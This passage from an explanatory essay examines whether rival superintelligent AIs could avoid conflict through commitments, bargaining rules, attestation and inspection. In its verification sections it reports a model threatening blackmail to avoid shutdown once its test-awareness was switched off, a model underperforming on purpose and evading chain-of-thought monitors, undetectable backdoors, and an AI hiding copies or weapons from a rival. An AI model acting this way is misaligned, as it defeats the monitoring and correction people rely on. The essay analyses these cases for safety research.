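| Fear of a rival that punishes cooperators | No | A submits a program that always attacks, because it thinks B may treat a more cooperative program even worse |

The Center on Long-Term Risk considers the list complete except for a few implausible cases, and thinks the last row is implausible too. The list leaves out agents that do not mind fighting, because war does not keep them from an outcome they would prefer.

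Letting the sides read each other's code does not solve the problem if they have to choose their programs in advance. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two people send AI assistants to arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both people get nothing. Each person thinks the other's program will probably insist on its own favourite slot, but will yield if it meets a program that never gives way. Submitting a program that never gives way is then the best reply, as long as the chance of meeting the flexible program is above one in three. Both people do so, and the meeting never happens, because the programs can read each other perfectly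 but are already fixed.

### Commitment races

If B can see A's demand before making its own, it will yield, because 0.4 is better than 0.2. The side that commits first therefore gets 0.6, so each has a reason to hurry. Similarly, in the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. It calls them both bullies and cowards, because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in, and will give in to any credible threat unless they have a reputation to protect.

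In Kokotajlo's race to commit "first", an agent loses if it learns of its rival's commitment before making its own, regardless of which commitment was made earlier. Studying a rival is therefore risky, because the agent may discover a commitment that it must then give in to. Both sides would do better if they both thought carefully before committing, but each does better individually by committing early, when it knows less. Kokotajlo thought the pressure to commit early would be worst if others could observe an agent's reasoning and act on it, since the agent could not bluff and would want to commit before thinking any longer.

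Faster inspection helps only a little. If A and B each commit at a random moment within the same hour, and it takes six minutes for one to verify the other's commitment, both will commit without knowing that the other has about 19% of the time. If it takes one minute, this falls to about 3%. But each would rather commit at the start of the hour than at a random moment, and if both do, no speed of inspection will prevent the clash.

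Kokotajlo answered several objections. One was that a superintelligence would not be so stupid. He replied that the race would push AIs to commit before they had become wise enough to avoid the mistake. Another was that threats and costly fights are rather rare among people today. He replied that an AI, unlike a person, could bind itself permanently by changing its code, and that some AIs might be harder to retaliate against. A third was that an AI that fell for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for other silly arguments of the same kind, and so would be too foolish to be dangerous. He hoped this was true but did not want to rely on it. He described his claims as vaguely stated and weakly held.

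The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argued that an agent could resist this sort of influence by not simulating its rival until it had committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author still made the more modest but useful claim that the proposal might keep a small overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster.

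### Two fair answers

Two sides could clash even if each demanded only what it considered fair. Kokotajlo imagined two AIs that resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but have slightly different ideas of what bullying is. One uses the bargaining solution proposed by John Nash, and the other uses the one proposed by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into war.

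Nash's solution picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over war. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. The two solutions pick the same deal in symmetric cases. But suppose that A has no use for more than half of the prize, B can use all of it, and war is still worth 0.2 to each.

- Under Nash's solution, A gets 0.5 and B gets 0.5. The gains are 0.3 and 0.3, with a product of 0.09. If A got 0.4, the gains would be 0.2 and 0.4, with a product of only 0.08.
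- Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, A gets 0.4 and B gets 0.6. The most A could gain is 0.3. The most B could gain is 0.6, because A would fight rather than accept less than 0.2. With this division, A gains 0.2 and B gains 0.4, which is two-thirds of the maximum for each.

If A follows Nash and B follows Kalai and Smorodinsky, their demands add up to 1.1 and they fight, each believing that the other demanded more than its fair share. Nash's solution ignores deals that nobody would choose, so it makes no difference that A could not use a larger share. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution depends on the most each side could have hoped for, so A's limit does matter. By inspecting each other, A and B would learn that they disagree about fairness, and might learn why, but they would not learn which standard to use.

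### Sometimes refusing an unfair offer

Yudkowsky proposed a rule for agents in this position. Suppose a proposer offers you 4 coins out of 10, you think 5 would be fair, and neither of you gets anything if you refuse. Always accepting teaches proposers to offer you less, but always refusing leaves you both with nothing whenever you honestly disagree about what is fair. The rule is to accept with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5 coins, so it gains nothing by offering you less than you think is fair.

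In the dispute between the two standards, suppose B demands 0.6. A accepts with a probability just under 3/4, which keeps B's expected share just under 0.5, the most that A thinks B should have (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5). If instead A proposes an even split, B thinks A deserves only 0.4 and accepts with a probability just under 2/3. War breaks out about a quarter or a third of the time, depending on who proposes, instead of every time. The risk falls as the disagreement narrows. If B demanded 0.55, A would refuse only about one time in seven.

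The rule works by deterrence, so B has to know about it before making its demand. If B has already bound itself to demand 0.6, expecting A to give way, A gets 0.35 on average by following the rule and 0.4 by accepting. A might still follow the rule to influence others who are watching, or because it had bound itself to do so. B can be wrong about A's rule, just as it can be wrong about A's demand. A also has to know what B would get from the deal and from war, which B may have reasons to hide.

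### Agreeing on a way to disagree

The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that agents could make commitments in layers. If their demands clash, they try a second procedure to settle it, and if they clash over that, they try a third. In the example, A and B might agree to toss a fair coin whenever both demand 0.6. The winner gets 0.6 and the loser 0.4, so each gets 0.5 on average.

Two sides that would settle clashing commitments with a coin toss can still disagree about the odds. If A is stronger, it may want the odds to match its chance of winning a war, while B wants them even. Adding more layers of fallback helps if each offers a fresh chance to agree. If the chance of a clash at each layer is one in four, regardless of earlier clashes, then with three layers the chance that the sides clash at every one is one in 64. But a side that believes it deserves more may hold to that belief at every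 layer, and then extra layers only delay the war.

### Threats against things that do not matter

Another approach accepts that AIs will sometimes carry out their threats and tries to make this harmless. It gives an AI a surrogate goal, which means the AI treats a threat to do something benign exactly as it treats a threat against what its principal really values. The Center on Long-Term Risk's example of a benign act is simulating clouds. According to its *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

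Suppose A threatens to burn down a forest worth 0.4 to B's principal unless B pays 0.2, and B's AI pays nine times out of ten. On average, the principal loses 0.18 in payments and 0.04 in burnt forest. If B's AI has a surrogate goal that makes it object to simulated clouds as much as to a burnt forest, A can threaten to simulate clouds instead. A gets paid equally often, and the forest survives when B's AI refuses. The principal still loses the 0.18, because the surrogate goal reduces the harm when A carries out a threat but doesn't make threats less profitable.

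A will switch to the harmless threat only if it is sure that B's AI really cares about clouds, and if simulating them costs no more than burning the forest. A surrogate goal therefore requires a good deal of transparency. B's AI must also keep paying as often as before. Its principal will be tempted to make it refuse more often once refusing no longer puts the forest at risk, but then A will go back to threatening the forest.

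### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, which is what Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, in 2022, called a change to how a conflict is played out that leaves no side worse off, however the bargaining goes. DiGiovanni and colleagues give another example, a lottery with the same odds as a war, which Powell proposed for indivisible prizes. Both sides can see that the lottery is better than war without knowing the odds or agreeing on them.

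Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how this can work in a version of Chicken. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so it would never concede by default. But the total of 8 is more than the players can get from any other outcome, and they can share it if they can make binding commitments and payments. They agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, reveal their choices, and then act and pay each other according to a table fixed in advance.

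| What the players choose | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
| Only player 1 dares | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Neither dares | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

For example, if only player 1 writes "dare", player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 3, which leaves player 1 with 5 and player 2 with 3. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players' incentives don't change, and daring is still the better choice only if the other player will swerve more than five times in six. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore expect people to play the new game as they would have played the old one, and nobody can do worse in it.

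This exact method does not work for A and B. When their demands don't clash, they already share the whole prize, so neither can gain without the other losing. Only the 0.2 that each gets from a clash can be improved for both, and raising it makes demanding 0.6 less risky.

DiGiovanni and colleagues raise it anyway, using programs that can renegotiate. Each program has a default demand. If both programs can renegotiate, they work out what their defaults would lead to, and if the result is wasteful, each proposes an improvement. If they propose the same one, they adopt it. Otherwise they carry out their defaults. In the scheduling example, the assistants would meet in slot 3 whenever their defaults clashed. The paper shows that, under fairly mild assumptions, each player prefers a program that can guarantee it at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. One assumption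 is that no rival will punish a program just for being willing to renegotiate.

For A and B, that lowest payoff is 0.4, so after a clash each would take 0.4 and they would leave 0.2 of the prize unused. Each would get twice what it gets from a war, but no less than it gets by yielding to the larger demand, so neither has any reason to yield. Demanding 0.6 gives A 0.6 if B demands 0.4, and 0.4 if B demands 0.6, while demanding 0.4 gives A 0.5 or 0.4. Both would demand 0.6 every time and end up with 0.4 each, less than the 0.467 they would average in the equilibrium where they sometimes fight. Even if a clash were worth only 0.3 to each, the larger demand would be worthwhile once the chance that the other will yield is above one in two, instead of two in three when a clash means war. The improvement is safe only if both sides make the same demands as they would have made without it.

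Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose keeping the demands the same by selling the surplus to an outsider. A and B could promise that if their demands clash, they will divide the prize peacefully, keep 0.2 each, and give the other 0.6 to whoever holds a certain contract. They sell the contract beforehand and split the price. A buyer who expects a clash one time in nine would pay up to 0.067, so A and B could each gain up to 0.033 whether or not their demands clash. A clash hurts them as much as war would have, so they make the same demands, but it destroys nothing. The buyer must have no influence on the bargaining, and needs some assurance that two superintelligences will pay it.

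There may also be several safe improvements, and then the two sides have to agree on one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested various kinds of safe improvement on randomly generated games with three to nine options a side, using 50,000 games of each size. Allowing payments between the players made improvements available much more often, but it also tended to make choosing among them more contentious, since any gain could be shifted from one player to the other.

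### When a little transparency is worse than none

The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that AIs that can commit and disclose information perfectly might avoid some kinds of conflict, while AIs only somewhat better at this than humans might fight more. One reason is that more credible commitments could encourage agents to make more threats.

Suppose A and B hold half the prize each, and A can bind itself to start a war unless B hands over 0.1. War is worth 0.2 to each, as before. A thinks there is an 80% chance that B would yield to a threat it believed, and a 20% chance that B has bound itself never to yield.

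| What the sides can see | What A does | Chance of war | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither can see the other's commitments | Makes no threat, since B would not believe it | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B can see A's commitment, but not the reverse | Threatens | 20% | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Each can see the other's commitments | Threatens only a B that will yield | 0 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Without transparency, A and B stay at peace because A's threat isn't credible. With partial transparency, B can verify the threat, so A gains by making it even though it leads to war one time in five. Full transparency prevents the war but doesn't restore the original division, and B would now do better as an agent that never yields, which starts another race to commit.

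### Waiting for proof in an AI race

A similar problem may arise in AI development. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would prefer to slow down if their competitors did too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models why such firms might fail to coordinate. Two firms advance their technology until they choose to stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As long as either firm continues, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

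The model focuses on the stage where the risk is high enough that each firm wants to stop if the other does. If both firms are known to be rational and each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop at once in every equilibrium. The model then adds a random delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped, and a chance that the rival is a "crazy" type that never stops.

A delay on its own makes stopping less attractive, because the firm that stops falls behind until its rival notices. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), another model of AI firms trying to keep to an agreed pace, has a similar result. The longer a firm's internal progress stays hidden, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more it gains by breaking the agreement. This suggests that faster detection should always help.

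Fudenberg and Koh found that it does not when trust is limited, because a firm can also keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. The table shows the value of each plan under their formulas, for one set of parameters and about an 8% chance that the rival is rational. The unit of time is the average wait before disaster if the race continues, and payoffs are multiples of the firm's current profit per unit of time.

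| Average delay before detection | Stop together at an agreed moment | Race on until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop alone and hope the rival follows | Race for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a delay of 4, waiting for proof is so dangerous that a firm does better to stop at the agreed moment. A joint stop can therefore hold, although racing for ever is also an equilibrium. With a delay of 1, each firm would rather wait for proof, so neither stops and disaster is certain in every equilibrium. With a delay of 0.5, a rational rival would follow so quickly that stopping alone is better than racing for ever, and disaster is no longer certain. The harmful range covers delays from about 0.56 to 2.3. Below that range, at this level of trust, two rational firms in the model can still race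 for ever with a probability of up to 90% at a delay of 0.5, and up to 30% if detection is instant.

These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for real companies. An 8% chance of a rational rival is enough for cooperation in this example only because the race is so deadly. The result also assumes that a firm cannot restart after stopping, and Fudenberg and Koh expect that allowing restarts would change the analysis. But the temptation to wait for proof is not limited to firms. Two superintelligences that had each agreed to give up a weapon could both wait for the other to do it first.

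Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in issue 468 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, read the paper as an argument for companies to share information and for building tools to verify it, as governments did for nuclear arms control. The model supports this conclusion if the tools are fast enough or the firms trust each other enough. But at the level of trust in the table, a verification scheme that cut the delay from 4 to 1 would remove the only equilibrium in which the firms stop.

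## Whether one AI could verify another

Conditional disclosure and programs that bind their owners both assume that A can check what B is. Before relying on B's program, A has to confirm that this is the program that acts for B everywhere. A also has to work out what the program will do, and to rule out any arrangement B has made to get round it. Each task needs different tools:

| What A has to establish | What could help | What would still be uncertain |
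|---|---|---|
| The program on show is the one that runs | Secure chips, or mathematical proofs about computations | What the program will do |
| How the program will behave | Tools for reading neural networks, or simulation | Rare, disguised or planted behaviour |
| B has nothing in reserve elsewhere | Searching for B's other computers and tracing its history | Anything the search misses |

### How sure A has to be

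A can accept some doubt about whether B is genuine. In the first-strike example, A gets 0.55 if both sides keep the deal, 0.45 if both attack and 0.3 if only B does. If A submits a program that attacks, B will attack too whether or not it is genuine, so A gets 0.45. Let v be A's estimate of the chance that B is genuine. Keeping the deal is worth 0.55v + 0.3(1 − v) to A, which is more than 0.45 if v is above 0.6. B needs the same confidence in A.

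If the prize were ten times as valuable and war did the same damage, each side would need to be about 94% sure, because a war that both started would then be nearly as good as the deal.

A clean inspection raises A's confidence in B much only if the inspection would probably have caught a treacherous B. Suppose A starts out thinking that B is as likely to be treacherous as genuine, and the inspection never flags a genuine B. If the inspection would catch one treacherous B in three, a clean result raises A's confidence that B is genuine to 60%. To raise it to 94%, the inspection would have to catch 14 out of 15.

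### Checking that the code is real

Some chips contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose contents the machine's owner can neither read nor alter. Such a chip can prove to someone far away what it is running, in a procedure called remote attestation:

1. The chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
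2. The chip signs the hash with a secret key that nobody can extract from it.
3. A checks the signature, and compares the hash with that of the program B has shown.

According to the survey *AI Identity* (2026), the verifier does not need physical access to the machine. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents a system called Omega that covers an agent's code, its language model, the add-on networks that adjust the model, and the user's inputs. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), agents using such a system can include the resulting fingerprint in their messages so that others can check them before cooperating.

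*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes two methods that don't need secure chips. The verifier can repeat the computation, or the agent can supply a cryptographic proof that covers every step a network took to produce an output. With the proof, the verifier doesn't have to run the network again.

These methods work best when B is willing to show its code. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a fingerprint is informative only to someone who knows which code it belongs to. If B keeps its code secret, A learns that some program ran unaltered, but not whether that program is safe. Even if B proved that a secret program was safe, A would not know whether B was running it. An auditor could solve this by inspecting the code in private and publishing a verdict together with the fingerprint. A would then only need to trust the auditor and check that B's chip reports the same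 fingerprint.

A also has to trust whoever made the chip. Two companies today can rely on an outside manufacturer, but a superintelligence that built its own chips could keep the secret keys and sign anything. One proposal from an online discussion times the reply instead of relying on keys. A sends B code that takes 10 seconds to run on a known type of chip and 20 seconds on the fastest known imitation. If the answer takes 10.5 seconds, B probably ran the code on the real chip. But B could pass with an imitation if it had secretly built faster hardware.

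Even perfect attestation covers only the software on the machine that supplies it. According to *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, an agent that passes can still silently acquire new tools, which are other programs it can act through. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) therefore calls for attestation of both the platform an agent runs on and what the agent can do.

### Predicting what a neural network will do

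Many early writers on AI safety expected advanced AIs to have compact designs, perhaps with their goals written as formulas. Two such AIs could read each other's code much as a mathematician reads a proof. The post *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* argues that this picture fits badly with recent progress, which has come mostly from training ever larger networks. Such networks may be as opaque to each other as human brains are. They could even be worse than people at judging each other's honesty, because people share an evolutionary history that adapted them to social life, while AIs from different developers may have little in common.

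Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a similar view of today's systems in *An Alien Mind*, writing that developers grow an AI more than they design it, by repeating a simple optimisation step many times with enormous computing power. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside the result, but they cannot describe its overall behaviour in a way they can fully understand. They also have no satisfactory theory of how a model will act in situations unlike its training. Pachocki thinks they are unlikely to find one soon, at least without help from more powerful AI.

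Superintelligences might supply that help. The post on promises expresses doubt that superior intelligence would be enough, and notes that humans, with 86 billion neurons, still cannot explain most of what a worm with 302 neurons does. One reader objected that, as far as they knew, scientists have a map of the worm's connections but not their strengths. An AI that handed over its weights (the numbers that determine how a network responds) would give its rival the kind of information that the worm's researchers lack.

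With B's weights, A could run a copy of B instead of trying to understand it. Another reader suggested that two AIs of roughly human intelligence could put copies of each other in invented situations, such as a chance to betray a partner, and watch what they did. But if B would betray A in one situation in a million, A would need about three million trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. Fast computers could run that many, but it may be harder to fake the situation that matters most, in which B has a real chance to defeat A for good.

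The copy might also realise that it was being tested. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model never blackmailed the executive, but internal patterns associated with the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared before it had written anything. When the researchers switched off the patterns related to being tested, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. A copy's good behaviour in simulation may therefore be weak evidence of how the original would behave. The experiment also suggests a remedy, since A could switch off the same kind of pattern in its copy of B if it could find all of them.

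A could instead judge B by its record. But the stakes may grow over time, and an agent that plans to cheat once, when it can win everything, has every reason to be honest until then. A reader of the post on promises replied that agents could use their early dealings to ensure that many small decisions, rather than a few large ones, settle the outcome. Honesty would then remain worthwhile.

### How well developers can read their own models

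Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations recommended reading these steps for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and final answers.

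Chain-of-thought monitoring has since become less reliable for OpenAI's most capable models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI nonetheless concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading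 the chain of thought.

Pachocki gives three reasons for the decline. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and because developers have to supervise those messages, it is harder to keep training pressure off the reasoning. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any of it down. Fortune (2026) reported that a new, more efficient process used in Astra leaves part of the reasoning outside natural language, which may add to the problem. OpenAI researchers said they had limited its use and accused the press of causing undue alarm.

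Researchers can also try to read a network's internal activity. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes training one copy of a model to turn its internal states into text, and another copy to reconstruct those states from the text. The more accurate the reconstruction, the better the text must have captured the original states. Anthropic tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motivation. An auditor with the tool but without the training data identified the motivation 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without the tool.

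If A's inspection of B were only that good, a clean result would raise A's confidence from 50% to about 54%, short of the 60% needed in the first-strike example. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's auditor had to name the motivation, while A would need only good grounds for suspicion. The explanations can also be wrong, and producing them is expensive.

The patterns that Anthropic's researchers read in the blackmail scenario account for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, the model still wrote fluently and recalled facts, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. This is mildly encouraging for verification, because a plan to betray someone probably takes several steps and so might show up in the patterns that can be read, though a habit or reflex might not.

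Two superintelligences might read each other far better than people can read Claude, though they might also be better at concealment. Claude's developers hold its weights and training data and can run it as often as they like, while a rival AI would have only what the other chose to hand over.

### Planted behaviour that inspection cannot find

Under certain assumptions, cryptographers have proved that some hidden behaviour cannot be detected. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. A backdoor in a classifier lets anyone with a secret key slightly change any input so that the classifier gives whatever answer they want. For example, a bank might buy a program for judging loan applications without knowing that the seller could get any application approved by altering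 a few digits.

They proved two main results:

- A malicious trainer can put a backdoor into any classifier so that someone who can only submit inputs and see the answers cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original versions differ.
- For two simple training methods, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone with the complete network and its training data. No efficient procedure can tell the altered network from an honest one. The trainer can follow the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers it uses.

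Both results assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any feasible computer to solve. Cryptographers think this is likely but have not proved it. If they are right, the results also apply to superintelligences, because greater intelligence would not make these problems feasible to solve.

Goldwasser and colleagues' result on backdoors that stay hidden under full inspection matters for AIs that show each other their weights. B's program could contain a response to a signal that only B knew how to send, and A could read every number in the program without finding it. The researchers did not prove this for large language models, and they left open which other training methods are vulnerable.

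A could prevent this by checking how B's program was made. An honest trainer can prove that it carried out the training correctly if the verifier supplies the random numbers or both sides generate them together. This helps with a program that A and B train jointly, such as a successor, but not with B itself, which has already been trained. The check is also much harder if the trainer chooses the training method as well as running it. Adding random noise to a program's inputs can disable a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the triggering changes are, and a trainer who expects the noise can plan for it.

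### Arrangements outside the program

Suppose B rebuilds itself so that A can understand every part of it. According to *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, B might still have secretly changed something in its surroundings beforehand. It could have left behind a hidden copy of itself or a weapon on a timer. B might even have erased its memory of doing so, in which case A would find no sign of deception in B's program.

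A proof about a program cannot show what else exists in the world. A would have to look for traces of anything B had hidden, such as missing resources or small inconsistencies in B's account of its past. The post says it would be impossibly strict to demand that neither side hide anything relevant, because even tiny differences in what two agents know could matter.

Whether a hidden reserve leads to war depends on its size and the stakes. Suppose A and B agree to split a prize evenly because the odds look even, but B has a reserve that lowers A's real chance of winning to 45%. If war costs each side 10% of the prize's value, B will accept any deal that gives A less than 55% of the prize, so the even split holds. If the prize is ten times as valuable and war does the same damage, B will fight unless A gets less than 46%, so the even split fails.

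### Hotz's objection and the arena

In August 2023 the programmer George Hotz debated Yudkowsky about the dangers of AI, and they disagreed about whether two superintelligences could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Hotz, writing as geohot (2023) in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, said he was 99% sure that complex real-world systems could not do this in limited time. He accepted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had shown it was possible for one class of idealised programs that reason about proofs, but he could not see how practical AIs would prove such things about each other. He expected AIs to remain "inscrutable weight matrices", and thought this was good.

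Hotz also objected to the premise that the programs can read each other. He wrote that the last thing he would want to do in a negotiation is hand over his source code. People discussing the debate online also raised the worry from the 2017 thread that a rival might fake its code. One AI could claim to be a copy of another and lie about its settings, or show an unaltered copy of itself while a modified version fought.

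In the same discussion, someone replied that the AIs need not show themselves to each other. Each could write a separate program to negotiate for it and submit that program to an arena, a sealed environment that reveals only the verdict. Each side would want its negotiator to be easy to understand, since the other negotiator has to reason about it. DiGiovanni and Clifton's secure box is similar, except that the AIs put copies of themselves into it.

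This largely answers the worry about exposure, but another participant pointed out that an AI could submit a negotiator that knew nothing about the AI's real aims, let it win as many concessions as possible, and then break the deal. The person who proposed the arena replied that they were arguing only that secrecy and opacity need not prevent agreement if both sides respect the verdict.

The arena therefore helps only where something else makes the verdict binding. In the example of preventive war, a verdict that gave B 0.6 of every period's yield would be no more reliable than A's promise unless A had also bound the version of itself that controlled its forces, and B could verify that. The arena also would not make B's claims about its cost of fighting more believable.

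### Arbiters, go-betweens and redesign

If neither A nor B can read the other, they could jointly build an arbiter that can read both. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* proposes one with far more computing power than any of its users, which would check their intentions without punishing anyone. Neither side could easily bias it if both watched its construction. They could also jointly generate the random numbers used in its training, which would remove one way to plant a backdoor.

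The arbiter would have to stay far ahead of its users as they improved, and they would have to supply the resources for its growth. In the even-odds case, peace saves the two sides 0.2 of the prize, so an arbiter that used up more than this would not be worth building. The post suggests that AIs might need one only during an unstable early period, until they have made the most valuable agreements. A reader asked whether such a powerful system would amount to a singleton, a single agent that dominates all the others. Rivals that fear each other would also have reason to fear an arbiter stronger than either of them.

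An easier option is to use trust that already exists. Suppose A can read B because they share many components, and B trusts C because they have a long history together. A and C can then check their agreements through B. According to the post, economists have found ways to divide gains that reward group members for connecting others, which could give B a reason to help. But trust weakens with each link. If each link is independently 90% reliable, a chain of two is 81% reliable and a chain of five is 59% reliable, just below what the first-strike example requires. B may also have reasons to mislead A or C.

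AIs could also redesign themselves to be easier to understand. They might lose less performance than expected, because many different models can often do the same task about equally well, and some of them may be easy to understand. According to the post, this probably doesn't extend to general intelligence in a competitive setting. The post also predicts that early AIs would be bad at making believable promises despite superhuman abilities in other areas, though some of their successors might become good at it after deliberate redesign. As long as designs that are easier to understand perform worse, each side will want the other to switch first.

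Verification usually takes effort from both sides, so the post concludes that AIs may find it easier to make believable promises than believable threats. B has a reason to help A prove that it will keep a deal, but does better not to look when A wants to prove that it will carry out a threat. This would reduce the danger from partial transparency. However, a simple automatic device, such as a weapon that fires when a sensor detects an attack, can make a threat believable because it is easy to understand from outside. Such devices are too crude for most cooperative agreements and can go off by mistake.

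### Able to fight before able to verify

Even if mature superintelligences could solve all these problems, conflict might break out before AIs reach that stage. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a scenario in which early AIs can start destructive conflicts well before they can inspect their opponents' workings or design trustworthy successors. Until then, they might be little better than humans at solving problems of information and commitment.

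Competition could prolong the period. An AI that spends time designing a more transparent successor may fall dangerously behind a rival that spends the same time building up strength. If becoming more transparent would lower B's chance of winning from 0.6 to below 0.45, the threshold for attacking in the preventive-war example, B would do better to attack than to begin the redesign. The two could agree to redesign themselves at the same pace, but each would need to check that the other was doing so, which they cannot yet do well.

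The evidence from 2026 fits this order so far, because AI's ability to attack grew while people's ability to read its reasoning shrank. OpenAI reported in a single document that Astra was harder to monitor and that it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This is only a partial parallel, since breaking into computers is very different from winning a war, and people monitoring an AI are in a different position from two AIs inspecting each other.

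Developers could still hold back more capable systems until tools that read a network's internal activity worked, which might let AIs check one another before they were strong enough to fight. Rival developers that did not wait would weaken this protection. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress, and wants developers to scale up only as far as their confidence in safety allows. He hopes to recover some of the lost ground by combining chain-of-thought monitoring with tools that read internal activity.

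## Whether AI systems resemble the theory's unitary, rational states

Fearon's bargaining model assumes that each state is a single actor that bears its own losses. Even if two superintelligences could read each other perfectly, the model would fit them only if each were such an actor. In the 2017 thread, the participant who recalled Fearon's article thought that one part of a superintelligence might start a war, take most of the gains and leave most of the losses to the rest, as selfish leaders can.

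### Deciders who do not bear the losses

In the even-odds case, war costs A 0.1, so A as a whole prefers peace whenever its share is above 0.4. Suppose whoever decides for A gets everything A wins but bears only a tenth of A's cost of fighting. War is then worth 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.49 to the decider. If A's share is 0.45, the decider gains by attacking, even though A as a whole loses.

B can still prevent this war by offering more, because the bargaining range now runs from 0.49 to 0.6. If B's decider is equally sheltered from the costs of war, the range runs only from 0.49 to 0.51. A narrower range makes the other causes of war more dangerous. In the private information example, A makes the safe demand of 0.55 if its decider bears the full cost of 0.2. A decider who bears only 0.02 expects 0.615 from demanding 0.75, and so makes that demand, which leads to war half the time.

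*Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) studies deciders who are also sheltered from defeat. It defines political bias as the decider's share of the country's possible gains from war, divided by the decider's share of what the country has at risk. In one example, two countries each have a wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. War costs each of them 10, and the loser must also give the winner 40. On average, each country gains 20 from a war and loses 30, so B will pay up to 10 to avoid one if its decider is unbiased. The table shows whether 10 is enough to prevent war when A's decider keeps all of A's gains but bears only some of its losses.

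| Share of A's losses the decider bears | Political bias | What war is worth to the decider | Can a payment from B prevent war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 20 − 30 = −10 | No payment needed |
| Half | 2 | 20 − 15 = 5 | Yes, between 5 and 10 |
| A third | 3 | 20 − 10 = 10 | Yes, exactly 10 |
| A tenth | 10 | 20 − 3 = 17 | No |

If both deciders bear less than two-thirds of their countries' losses, both want war, and no payment in either direction will stop them.

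Neither side in this model has any secrets, and both can keep their promises, so transparency and binding programs would not prevent the war. Jackson and Morelli proved that two unbiased countries can always avoid war if they can pay each other and the one that is paid can bind itself to peace. They suggest this may be why democracies rarely fight each other, assuming that democratic leaders tend to be less biased.

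### Where the bias could come from in an AI

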